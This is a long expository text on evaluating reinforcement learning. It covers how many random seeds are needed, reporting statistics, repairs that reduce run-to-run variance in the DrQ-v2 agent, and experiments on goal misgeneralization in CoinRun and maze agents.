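The profile's curve starts below 100 percent because one run failed, and it has a long, low tail on the right because one run scored extremely high. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's at every threshold, the first algorithm is better by any of these summaries. On real benchmarks the curves usually cross, so one algorithm may fail less often while the other reaches higher scores.

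Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published results on six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers had claimed to beat. The algorithms may still differ, since SPR's lead over DER was also not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. The team therefore advises researchers to report intervals instead of significance tests, because many readers take "not significant" to mean "no difference".

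Agarwal and colleagues' preference for the bootstrap is compatible with the advice of Colas and colleagues, who tested a single task. Five runs on one task give five scores, whereas five runs on 26 games give 130. Agarwal and colleagues checked both situations and found that bootstrap intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, while intervals for a summary of all 26 games were reliable with 5 to 10.

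### How far three, five or ten runs go

*CRAX* reports a more encouraging result. Its simulator is fast enough to allow 20 training runs of every method on all eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, half the width of the 95 percent interval was about 90 percent of the mean with 2 runs, 40 percent with 3 and 22 percent with 5. *CRAX* concludes that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, but uses ten for its main results.

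Part of this steep improvement comes from the usual way of calculating intervals for small samples, which multiplies the standard error by a factor that allows for not knowing the true spread. That factor falls from 12.7 with two runs to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. After that it changes little, and the interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. At that rate, getting from 22 percent to 5 percent would take 50 to 100 runs. So the CRAX and Atari figures are compatible. Five runs can separate algorithms whose scores differ by half, but neither study gives reason to trust five runs for a 10 percent difference.

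The average also hides large differences between tasks. With ten runs, the figure was around 5 percent on two tasks and around 30 percent on three others.

Tasks on which a run either succeeds or fails are even harder to evaluate. The MountainCar program in *RLDISCOVER* failed in two of three runs in one test but succeeded in eight of ten in a larger one. If its true success rate is 80 percent, at least two of three runs will fail about 10 percent of the time, and all three will succeed about 51 percent of the time, making the algorithm look perfectly reliable. Distinguishing an 80 percent success rate from a 50 percent one, at the usual significance threshold and power, takes about 36 runs of each algorithm.

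*RLDISCOVER* reports a more extreme case, in a task where a robot picks up an object and places it. One algorithm earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs. The paper reports the average, 964.7, as a 141-fold improvement over a baseline that averaged 6.8, but two of the three runs scored below that baseline average and none came near 964.7. "One success in three runs" would describe the result better, though three runs are too few to tell us much about the true success rate.

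### Trimmed averages and failed runs

The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of scores, where failed runs end up. In the invented example, changing the 0.2 and one of the 0.3s to zero would make three of the twelve runs failures, but the interquartile mean would still be 0.55. On Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum task, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed. If the failed runs score 0 and the successful ones all score the same, the mean is about 70 percent of a successful run's score, but the interquartile mean is about 90 percent.

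Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) use the mean for this reason in *Position*. They accept that trimmed averages need fewer runs, but argue that anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably on each problem has to count the bad results. Patterson and colleagues are also wary of dropping outliers. Animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform badly, but they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to exclude a failed run.

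Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean together with the performance profile, which keeps failed runs visible, and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, usually 1. In the example the gap is 0.44, and it would rise to 0.48 with the two additional failures. The objection therefore applies to papers that publish only the interquartile mean. However, a low score in the pooled data may come from a hard game rather than a failed run. The 0.2 that the interquartile mean discards was an ordinary result for game A, so a researcher who cares about reliability would do better to report the failure rate on each task.

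### Whether the intervals themselves can be trusted

Three runs may give similar scores by chance and produce a narrow interval, as happened on two CRAX tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times per game, drew 10,000 small samples of those runs, and counted how often the 95 percent interval contained the result from all 200. It did so less than 95 percent of the time with three runs per game, and about 95 percent of the time with ten. They suggest that researchers who can train only three runs calculate a wider interval, for instance by using a higher nominal percentage.

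Jordan and colleagues got a more pessimistic answer. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 simple environments about 334,000 times each, treated the results as the true values, and simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes. Depending on how they weighted the environments, the bootstrap intervals needed between 10 and 100 runs per environment to miss the true values at most 5 percent of the time. One weighting was reliable at small sample sizes only because its intervals were too wide to distinguish the algorithms. With equal weights and 100 runs, the average interval was still about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

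Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals for one summary of one algorithm at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. To meet that requirement, the bootstrap must estimate the far ends of the distribution, where a small sample contains almost no information. Requiring all the intervals to be right is also closer to what a reader of a ranking needs. Jordan and colleagues calculate that moving from the usual one to five runs to a reliable number would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation, which is infeasible when a single run takes hours.

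### Whether rankings are the right question

A ranking of algorithms also depends on how much weight each environment gets. Jordan and colleagues' *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) cites earlier work in which weighting all Atari games equally led to misleading claims of superhuman performance. It instead chooses the weights with a two-player game. One player picks algorithms to get the highest score, and the other picks weights to make that score as low as possible. The ranking uses the weights at which neither player can do better by changing its choice, so no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favour it. This method gives more uncertain results and needs more runs. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task.

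Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop relying on benchmarks alone as evidence for an idea. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91 percent of the papers with experiments measured performance, but only about 35 percent included controlled experiments designed to show how an algorithm works. Benchmark scores can show that an algorithm performed well, but not why. Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a specific hypothesis about it.

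In the grid-world audit, the LSTM's 25-point lead was real by every statistical standard in this section, since it was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. Most of the lead came from knowing how many steps had passed in the episode, although memory was the obvious explanation. The step count matters in this task because episodes stop after 32 steps and earlier success earns more reward. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the step count as an additional input, it succeeded 91.7 percent of the time on 64 new levels, against 95.0 percent for the LSTM. More runs of the original two networks would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have shown its cause.

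Controlled experiments still need several seeds, but often fewer than comparisons between similar algorithms, because a researcher can choose a question with a large expected effect. Reveron-Fonseca found that adding the clock raised the memory-free network's success by 26.6 points on average and helped on all ten seeds. The number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect, so at the same variance a 26.6-point effect takes about one twenty-eighth as many runs as a 5-point one. An engineer choosing between two algorithms a few points apart still needs dozens of runs of each.

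## The case that large differences between runs are a training fault that can be repaired

The number of runs needed to compare algorithms grows with the square of the standard deviation between runs, so a lab that cannot do more runs could instead look for agents that vary less. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) traced much of the variation in one popular kind of agent to a numerical fault in the network, and changed a few lines of code to prevent it. On five unstable tasks, the average standard deviation between runs fell from 181.0 to 81.8, while the average return rose from 404.8 to 594.0. By the power formula, detecting a difference of 100 points would take 52 runs of each algorithm at the original standard deviation and 11 at the reduced one.

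On this view, run-to-run variance is a defect in particular algorithms and networks, like a bug in a program. Better statistics would measure the defect more accurately but would not fix it.

### Forty runs on five unstable tasks

Bjorck and colleagues studied DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG that learns to control simulated robots from camera images and was among the best agents for that task. DDPG uses two networks, a critic that estimates an action's value and an actor that chooses the action.

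To find tasks with a large spread, the team took published results for DrQ-v2 on 21 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and divided each standard deviation by the mean. After dropping a near-duplicate, it kept the five tasks with the highest ratios. In these tasks, a two-legged figure walks (walker), a one-legged robot hops (hopper), a finger turns an object to a target (finger turn), an arm reaches for a small target (reacher), and a two-part pendulum swings itself upright (acrobot). The team trained 40 agents on each task for 1,000 episodes, changing only the seed. Returns on these tasks can range from 0 to 1,000.

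On walker, most agents learned to walk well, but several had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those never did. The mean return was 769.1 and the standard deviation 350.1, roughly what would result if eight of 40 agents scored zero and the rest scored about 960. The successful runs differed little from one another, so the spread on this task came mainly from outlier runs, which separated from the others early in training. Bjorck and colleagues avoided the interquartile mean because it would have discarded the runs they wanted to explain.

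### Ruling out the obvious causes

Bjorck and colleagues found little evidence that agents fail because of bad initial weights or unlucky first experiences. They trained agents in pairs that shared their initial weights and first batch of random experience but differed in all later randomness. If some starting points were bad, both agents in a pair would tend to do badly. Across ten pairs per task, the correlation between the partners' scores was close to zero on all five tasks. With only ten pairs, a single correlation has a chance error of about 0.3, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

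This result can be reconciled with the DQN experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which initial weights produced the largest spread in final scores among agents trained on the standard game. Nagarajan and colleagues found that runs diverged when only the weights varied, and Bjorck and colleagues found that they still diverged when the weights were fixed and nearly everything else varied. Both findings can hold if small differences grow during training, because any one source of randomness can then produce a large spread, even when another is removed. The two experiments also used different algorithms and tasks.

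Runs might also differ widely if an agent earns nothing on a task unless it finds a nearly perfect policy early. To test this, the team replaced a growing share of trained agents' actions with random ones. Returns fell gradually on every task, so imperfect policies still earned reward.

Evaluation noise could also make agents look more different than they are. The team scored each agent over ten episodes, and scores varied most from episode to episode on reacher. They estimated that scoring each agent over 100 episodes would have lowered the standard deviation between scores on reacher from about 230 to 192 and made almost no difference on walker.

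Bjorck and colleagues last tested whether the image encoder, the part of the network that processes images, caused the variance. An agent with a poor encoder cannot learn a good policy, and an agent with a poor policy sees few interesting images from which to improve its encoder. To avoid this problem, they gave new agents an encoder copied from a successful run halfway through training. The average standard deviation fell only from 181.0 to 174.2, and the average return fell from 404.8 to 363.8. They also tried self-supervised learning, which trains the encoder without rewards, here by teaching it to give matching descriptions of neighbouring video frames. Used early in training, it raised the average return slightly and left the spread about as large as before.

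### How saturated actions stop an agent from learning

The team then compared individual walker runs that had succeeded with ones that had failed. In the failed runs, the actions stayed close to their maximum size throughout training.

The actor's last layer produces a number u for each joint, and the agent passes it through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result a is the action, to which the agent adds some random noise for exploration. To improve the actor, training asks how the critic's estimate Q would change if the actor's weights θ changed slightly. By the chain rule, this is

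$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \times (1 - \tanh^2 u) \times \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is the slope of tanh, which is 0.42 when u is 1, about 0.01 when u is 3, and about 0.0002 when u is 5. A change in the weights therefore has about 2,000 times less effect on the action at u = 5 than at u = 1. The critic may correctly estimate that a gentler push would earn more, but almost none of that information reaches the actor's weights. Engineers call a function in this flat region saturated.

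Failed agents collected useful experience but could not learn from it. They received some reward from the beginning, and they kept exploring because the noise is added after tanh. All the walker runs seem to have begun in this state, and most later began to learn.

So far this is only a correlation, because saturated actions might be either a cause or a result of failed learning. The repairs are stronger evidence because they directly prevent large values of u.

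### What each repair changed

The simplest repair is to normalize the outputs of the last hidden layer, the features from which the actor computes u. Bjorck and colleagues divide the feature vector by its Euclidean length, so that it always has length 1. Each u is a weighted sum of the features, so its magnitude can no longer exceed the length of its weight vector. Large features can therefore no longer make u large, though large weights still can.

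Another repair adds a penalty to the training objective equal to 0.000001 times the sum of the squared u values. This tiny penalty is enough because the optimizer, Adam, scales its steps to the size of recent gradients. When the actor's ordinary gradient is near zero, the penalty determines the direction of the update and pulls u back towards the range where tanh is not nearly flat.

The team tested these and several standard ways of stabilizing neural networks, with ten runs of each version per task.

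| Change to the agent | Average return | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 |
| Normalize last features, actor only | 477.9 | 84.1 |
| Normalize last features, actor and critic | 568.2 | 92.3 |
| Penalize large u | 468.4 | 100.3 |
| Layer normalization | 507.1 | 141.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 279.1 | 105.2 |
| Raise learning rate gradually at the start | 384.1 | 168.5 |
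| Limit the size of gradients | 350.7 | 187.5 |

Layer normalization rescales the signals in every layer, and spectral normalization limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Spectral normalization reduced the spread between runs, but mainly by making agents worse, so the standard deviation needs to be read together with the return. For example, with ten times the usual learning rate, all ten unmodified hopper agents earned zero, so their standard deviation was also zero.

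On walker, normalizing the actor's features cut the standard deviation from 350.1 to 8.0, and the penalty cut it to 15.4. Both target large u, so saturation is a convincing cause of the walker failures. On finger turn, however, normalizing the actor's features barely changed the standard deviation (221.2 before and 227.9 after), so something else caused most of the variation. Normalizing the critic's features helped for a different reason. On reacher, the critic's estimates swung up and down early in training, which gives the actor a moving target, but they grew steadily with normalization.

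For the final comparison, Bjorck and colleagues combined three changes: normalized features in both networks, the penalty, and self-supervised learning during the first 10,000 steps. They trained 40 agents per task.

| Task | Return before | Return after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122.0 | 227.7 | 76.0 | 59.0 |
| Finger turn | 278.6 | 653.5 | 221.2 | 183.1 |
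| Hopper | 176.2 | 231.1 | 90.3 | 40.8 |
| Reacher | 678.0 | 893.4 | 167.3 | 120.0 |
| Walker | 769.1 | 964.2 | 350.1 | 6.2 |
| Average | 404.8 | 594.0 | 181.0 | 81.8 |

Walker accounts for about 69 percent of the fall in the average spread. Some of its improvement reflects the return ceiling of 1,000, since agents that average 964 have little room to differ. Without walker, the average spread falls by 27 percent, from 138.7 to 100.7, which is less than the overall fall. However, returns on the other four tasks also rose, so the spread shrank further relative to the mean. On finger turn, it fell from 79 to 28 percent of the mean.

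The scores of the 40 repaired walker agents had a standard deviation of 6.2. A single score of zero would have raised it to about 150, so none of the agents failed. Forty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7 percent.

### Results on 21 tasks

Repairs designed on five tasks might not help elsewhere, so the team tested the combined agent on the 16 remaining tasks without changing any settings. Across all 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half and returns usually rose. The team reports that variance fell by a factor of ten or more on four of the new tasks. Results got worse on two tasks, cheetah run and quadruped walk, although a higher learning rate improved both.

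Averages like this give most weight to the tasks with the largest spread. Bjorck and colleagues used published results to choose five of 21 tasks, and in those results the five account for about 45 percent of the summed standard deviation. This choice did not inflate the baseline, because they retrained the original agent with new seeds. But the result comes from a set of tasks that includes a few very unstable ones, and a lab whose tasks were already stable would gain less.

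The 16 added tasks also had only ten runs each, so an agent that still failed in 10 percent of runs would have a 35 percent chance of succeeding in all ten.

### Tasks with sparse rewards

Four of the five tasks with the largest remaining spread have sparse rewards, so the agent earns nothing until it nearly completes the task. For these tasks, Bjorck and colleagues suspected a safeguard called clipped double Q-learning. A single critic tends to overestimate, so DrQ-v2 trains two and uses the lower estimate. If one critic outputs zero everywhere and rewards are almost always zero, the lower estimate is zero, and training pushes the other critic towards zero too. The team saw the critics get stuck this way on pendulum swingup, where the agent must raise a pendulum and keep it up.

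The repair uses the average of the two estimates to train the critics but keeps the lower one to train the actor. Adding it to the already repaired agent raised the average return across the four sparse tasks from 689.7 to 787.8 and cut the average standard deviation from 248.2 to 143.2. It did not help on pendulum, where the standard deviation rose from 283.5 to 318.6. Using the average for both the critics and the actor lowered the average return to 505.4.

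Pendulum improved only when the team also extended self-supervised learning to the whole of training, which brought its standard deviation down to 24.2. Without the change to the critics, the same extension had reduced the return from 641.8 to 235.0 on another sparse task, in which a cart must swing up a pole. Repairs therefore interact, and an engineer cannot assume that the benefits of two useful changes will add up or that a change that doesn't help alone won't help in combination with others.

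With both changes, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's, which is the threefold reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Finger turn was still unstable, with a standard deviation of 135.6 on a mean return of 788.0. An agent that finds no reward in its early episodes has little to learn from, and normalization cannot provide that reward.

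### The same repairs on other algorithms

Bjorck and colleagues tested one agent and expected the right repairs to depend on the algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood tested the same feature normalization, with and without layer normalization, and found that normalization narrowed the spread for PPO but not for SAC, where the spread sometimes grew. They also compared each task's median return to avoid counting a collapse as an improvement. For PPO, the changes tended to narrow the spread with little loss in median return or to raise the median, and combining them worked best.

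Saturation could explain the difference. The PPO networks in this study use tanh in their hidden layers, where normalization can keep inputs out of tanh's flat regions. The SAC networks use ReLU, which does not flatten for large positive inputs. SAC also adds a bonus for acting randomly, which may discourage extreme actions. Earlier work cited by Bjorck and colleagues found saturated actions in SAC once the bonus was removed. Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison does not separate these explanations. They also kept the original settings for all versions, so a retuned SAC might respond differently.

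Whether a repair works can also depend on how it is implemented. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) examines a layer that rescales signals using either averages from the current batch of data or stored averages. When the critic judges the actor's new actions, one choice gave stable training and better performance than the unmodified agent, while the other made performance significantly worse.

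Tanaka and Mahmood's other comparisons support the idea that spread depends on the algorithm. On the 21 tasks where all four algorithms they tested made progress, the middle 90 percent of runs spanned on average 29 percent of the score range for PPO, 20 percent for SAC, 18 percent for TD-MPC2 and 12 percent for TD-MPC. The two TD-MPC algorithms, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it, also reached higher returns from far less data. However, even TD-MPC's 95th percentile run stayed below a return of 200 on 17 of 48 tasks. A stronger algorithm is not always much steadier. On five Atari games, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, more than doubled DQN's median score, but its runs still spanned 14 percent of the score range, against 17 percent for DQN.

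### Fixing the seed and fixing the data

Fixing the seed removes the spread between runs without repairing anything. In the hovering experiment in *GzDRL*, five runs with the same seed gave the same result, but across different seeds the return had a standard deviation of 7 percent of its mean.

The 7 percent is uncertain, because five runs are compatible with a true value between about 4 and 20 percent if returns follow a bell curve. The experiment also kept the simulator's seed and the robot's physical properties constant, so it measures variation under favourable conditions. Even with a fixed seed, the same code can produce a different agent on another machine. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their fully deterministic code on two machines with different graphics processors and software, the learning curves overlapped at first and then separated.

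Offline reinforcement learning is a more substantial change. The agent learns from recordings and does not act during training, so its early luck cannot determine what it sees next. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tests four offline algorithms on reaching specified goals in two mazes and two object-handling tasks, using 64 combinations of settings with five seeds for each. The variance in success between seeds, averaged over the combinations, was between 0.001 and 0.006 for every algorithm and task. On the paper's 0-to-1 success scale, that is a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

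These figures probably understate how much independent runs would differ. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every run in the last three from one shared network, as when several reinforcement learning runs start from the same pretrained language model. In those phases, the five seeds changed only the order of the data and the choice of practice goals. The averages also include many settings in which agents rarely succeeded and so had little room to differ. For two of the algorithms, the more successful settings often varied more between seeds, whereas on walker better agents were also more alike.

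### Equal returns and equal policies

Every repair in this section aims at equal returns, which may be enough for a lab that wants reproducible scores. But runs with similar scores can differ in what they have learned. Töpperwien and colleagues examined their agents' estimates of each recorded action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual prospects in that situation. On one maze, QRL and CRL reached 84 and 83 percent success at their best settings, but the correlation between seeds in how they ranked the actions was 0.95 for QRL and only 0.76 for CRL.

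Differences in ranking may never affect behaviour, and Töpperwien and colleagues did not test whether these did. Bjorck and colleagues scored each agent on the task it had trained on, where all 40 repaired walkers succeeded. They did not test whether the 40 would still behave alike in a changed environment. Returns on the training task cannot show this, because agents pursuing different goals can earn the same return there.

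## The case that training leaves the agent's goal undecided

On the underspecification view, seeds can matter even when every run reaches the top score, because both chance and inductive bias help determine which goal an agent learns. To find out how much each contributes, researchers train agents in settings where two goals coincide, then test them where the goals differ.

### Coins that moved after training

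Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun with the coin always against the wall at the right end. In these levels, an agent that runs to the right end earns the same 10 points as one that goes for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference between these two sets of levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls short of optimal on the intended one by more than a chosen amount. The definition is one-sided because it concerns only whether training on a level could ever penalize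 the unintended goal. Training on CoinRun's levels never penalized the agent for running to the right.

An agent might also miss the coin through lack of skill, so Langosco and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. They counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck. Reaching the end of the level without the coin counted as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had kept its skill at running and dodging.

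Counting collected coins alone would mislead, because an agent running right hits many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a policy that only moved or jumped right collected it in 55.50 percent. The team attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and shows the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence.

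Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition, which compares how well a goal and a fixed policy explain the agent's path. They scripted four kinds of path through a 20 by 20 grid. The estimated probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for a path that went efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The test shows that the definition can separate competence from goals, but only on scripted paths in a small grid. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and researchers have to rely on counts like those from CoinRun.

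Even within one CoinRun agent, training had not produced a single goal. PPO uses the same rewards to train a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward, and here the two shared most of a network. The critic gave its highest estimates to images of the end wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no measurable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the policy had also learned to seek the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but it ran through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

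When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. At 2 percent, a policy that ignores the coin would lose only about 1 percent of the available reward if it still collected about 55 percent of the randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy did. So the original agents probably ran past the coin because their training gave no extra reward for seeking it, not because PPO could not learn to seek it.

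### One hundred agents in a small maze

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested whether it would follow colour or shape in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. All of their experiments gave consistent results across several seeds.

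Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent, so an object in a large maze may be only a pixel or two across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. On many levels the agent could not have gone to the line deliberately, so the 89 percent figure overstates its preference for colour. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

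They therefore built simpler mazes, always 5 by 5 squares, in which both objects stay visible. The new objects use only pure colours. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other, and touching either object ends a test episode. These changes cut the compute for a run from about 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes, so they could repeat the training many times. The first agent went to the yellow gem, as before.

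Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find the yellow line, each for 10 million steps, changing only the random seed. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels.

- Competence was the average number of steps before the agent touched either object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps and an agent moving at random takes about 96.
- Preference was the share of levels on which the agent touched one object before the other. The word describes only how often the agent picks an object.

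A competent agent that pursues only the line will still sometimes walk over the gem because it lies on the route. To find out how often, the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, which the agent stepped on about 20 percent of the time. They therefore treated 80 percent as a full preference. On this scale, an agent that picks the gem on 80 percent of levels behaves as if the other object were not there, and an agent at 50 percent has no preference.

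Every agent faced the same 1,000 levels, and the standard error of an agent's measured preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents come from the agents themselves.

Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but were just as competent. This agrees with the result of Langosco and colleagues. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, many others still went to the gem, and most in both groups stayed competent. With a blue line, the agents went to the gem, and some lost their competence.

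The green line matters most for the argument about seeds. These agents had learned the same task with the same code, and they mostly agreed on the red-line test even though they had already learned different things. A researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that training reliably produces agents that follow colour.

### A choice between colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain these results by how the agent receives an image, which is simpler than supposing that some agents prefer shape and others colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either.

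The explanation is easiest to follow on a plain black background, where each object shows up only in the grids that make up its colour.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
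| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent that learned to use the green grid sees a green line exactly as it saw the yellow line in training, so it goes to the line. A red line does not appear in that grid, so the agent goes to the gem, the only object it can detect. An agent that learned to use the red grid does the reverse.

The original game has patterned backgrounds whose colours are spread unevenly over the three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why nearly all agents had agreed about the red line. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the red-line and green-line results became much more alike. The difference between red and green also disappeared with grey backgrounds, although more agents lost competence. When the agents trained on black backgrounds could choose between a red line and a green line, about half preferred each, and many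 had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that use both grids.

If the explanation is right, the agents that pick the green line over the red one should be the same agents that pick the yellow gem over the red line. A regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), which means that an agent's choice between the two lines accounts for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between gem and red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the researchers had expected a tighter fit. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. The grid it used cannot account for that order. It may have learned the shape of the line as well as a colour.

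One result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to find a red line on black, which is visible only in the red grid. Because the agents had no choice of grid, the researchers expected them all to generalize the same way. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. In the red grid the yellow line is identical to the training goal, so the agents that avoided it must have responded to something else. The researchers say they cannot explain this, but they suggest, based on other tests of the same agents, that some may treat green and blue lines like walls. A yellow line contains green, so this might also have turned some agents away from it, but nobody has tested that.

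The red-grid and green-grid agents also may not have different goals. If a green line is missing from the only grid an agent uses, then walking to the gem does not show that the agent ranks gems above lines. It may have learned the same goal as the other agent but a different way of recognizing it. Shah and colleagues' test of capability would be whether a little more tuning teaches the agent to find the green line. Either way, someone relying on the agent has the same practical problem, because the agent moves efficiently to the wrong object and this can't be predicted from its training score.

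### 512 agents and a few rare ones

In the scatter plots, a few agents lay far from all the others. To study such outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to find a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three grids, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools.

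Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, and strongly preferred purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 chose equally between white and yellow lines, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent on every test.

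The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. Agent-439's preference is not a fluke of testing, because 1,000 levels are enough to measure a strong preference accurately, but the search makes "one in 512" only a rough estimate of how common such agents are. At that rate, a lab that trained ten agents would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including one like it.

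The researchers attributed one odd result to chance. Agent-6406 appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which is inconsistent with any ranking, but its preferences lay between 45 and 50 percent.

### How far the maze results reach

Because the training seed also set the levels, two agents may have used different colour grids because they trained on different mazes. This is plausible on patterned backgrounds, since an agent whose levels contained more green patterns might find the red grid more useful. On black backgrounds the levels differ much less in colour, so the initial weights or the agent's early experience are a more likely cause. Training agents with every combination of, say, ten sets of initial weights and ten sets of levels would settle the question. If agents with the same levels used the same grid, the choice of levels would be responsible.

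The underspecification view holds in both cases, because neither the reward nor the level generator fixed the outcome. The remedy would differ, though, because a designer can choose the training levels but does not know which initial weights lead to which colour grid.

The artificial images are a more serious limit. Few things in a photograph are pure red plus pure green, so few real tasks offer two equally good cues as clearly as a yellow line on a black background does. Ramanauskas and Şimşek accept that their findings may apply only to toy problems and that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape. They expect agents trained on richer images to show real preferences between colour and shape.

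Equal reward also does not fully explain why agents learn unintended goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. Going to the corner then no longer earned full reward, but the agents kept going there until the region was quite large. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an analysis of one trained maze agent, reports that the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the corner, and very rarely gets stuck elsewhere. Because its behaviour depends on the level, this agent has no single goal that the seed could have determined.

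Shah and colleagues describe a similar mixture in a small game in which agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes could do well either by wanting shields only when monsters are near, as intended, or by always wanting them. Tested in 200-step episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected more apples than an agent with no interest in them would have, so their behaviour lay between the two goals. The reward contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agents collected some apples and never received reward for a shield, but this was not enough to correct them. When training episodes lasted 100 steps, the agents behaved almost as intended.

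### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, largely succeeded in predicting agents' behaviour on new levels from a description of their training. Nobody could do this if chance decided most of what agents learn.

Their agents move through 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 training objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of these agents on a second object in 96 chosen combinations, for a total of 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

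Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices fit a single ranking. They gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. For example, if an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring 73 percent of the time, and a blue ring over a black plus sign 73 percent of the time, it should pick the red cross over the black plus sign 88 percent of the time. They worked out each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together.

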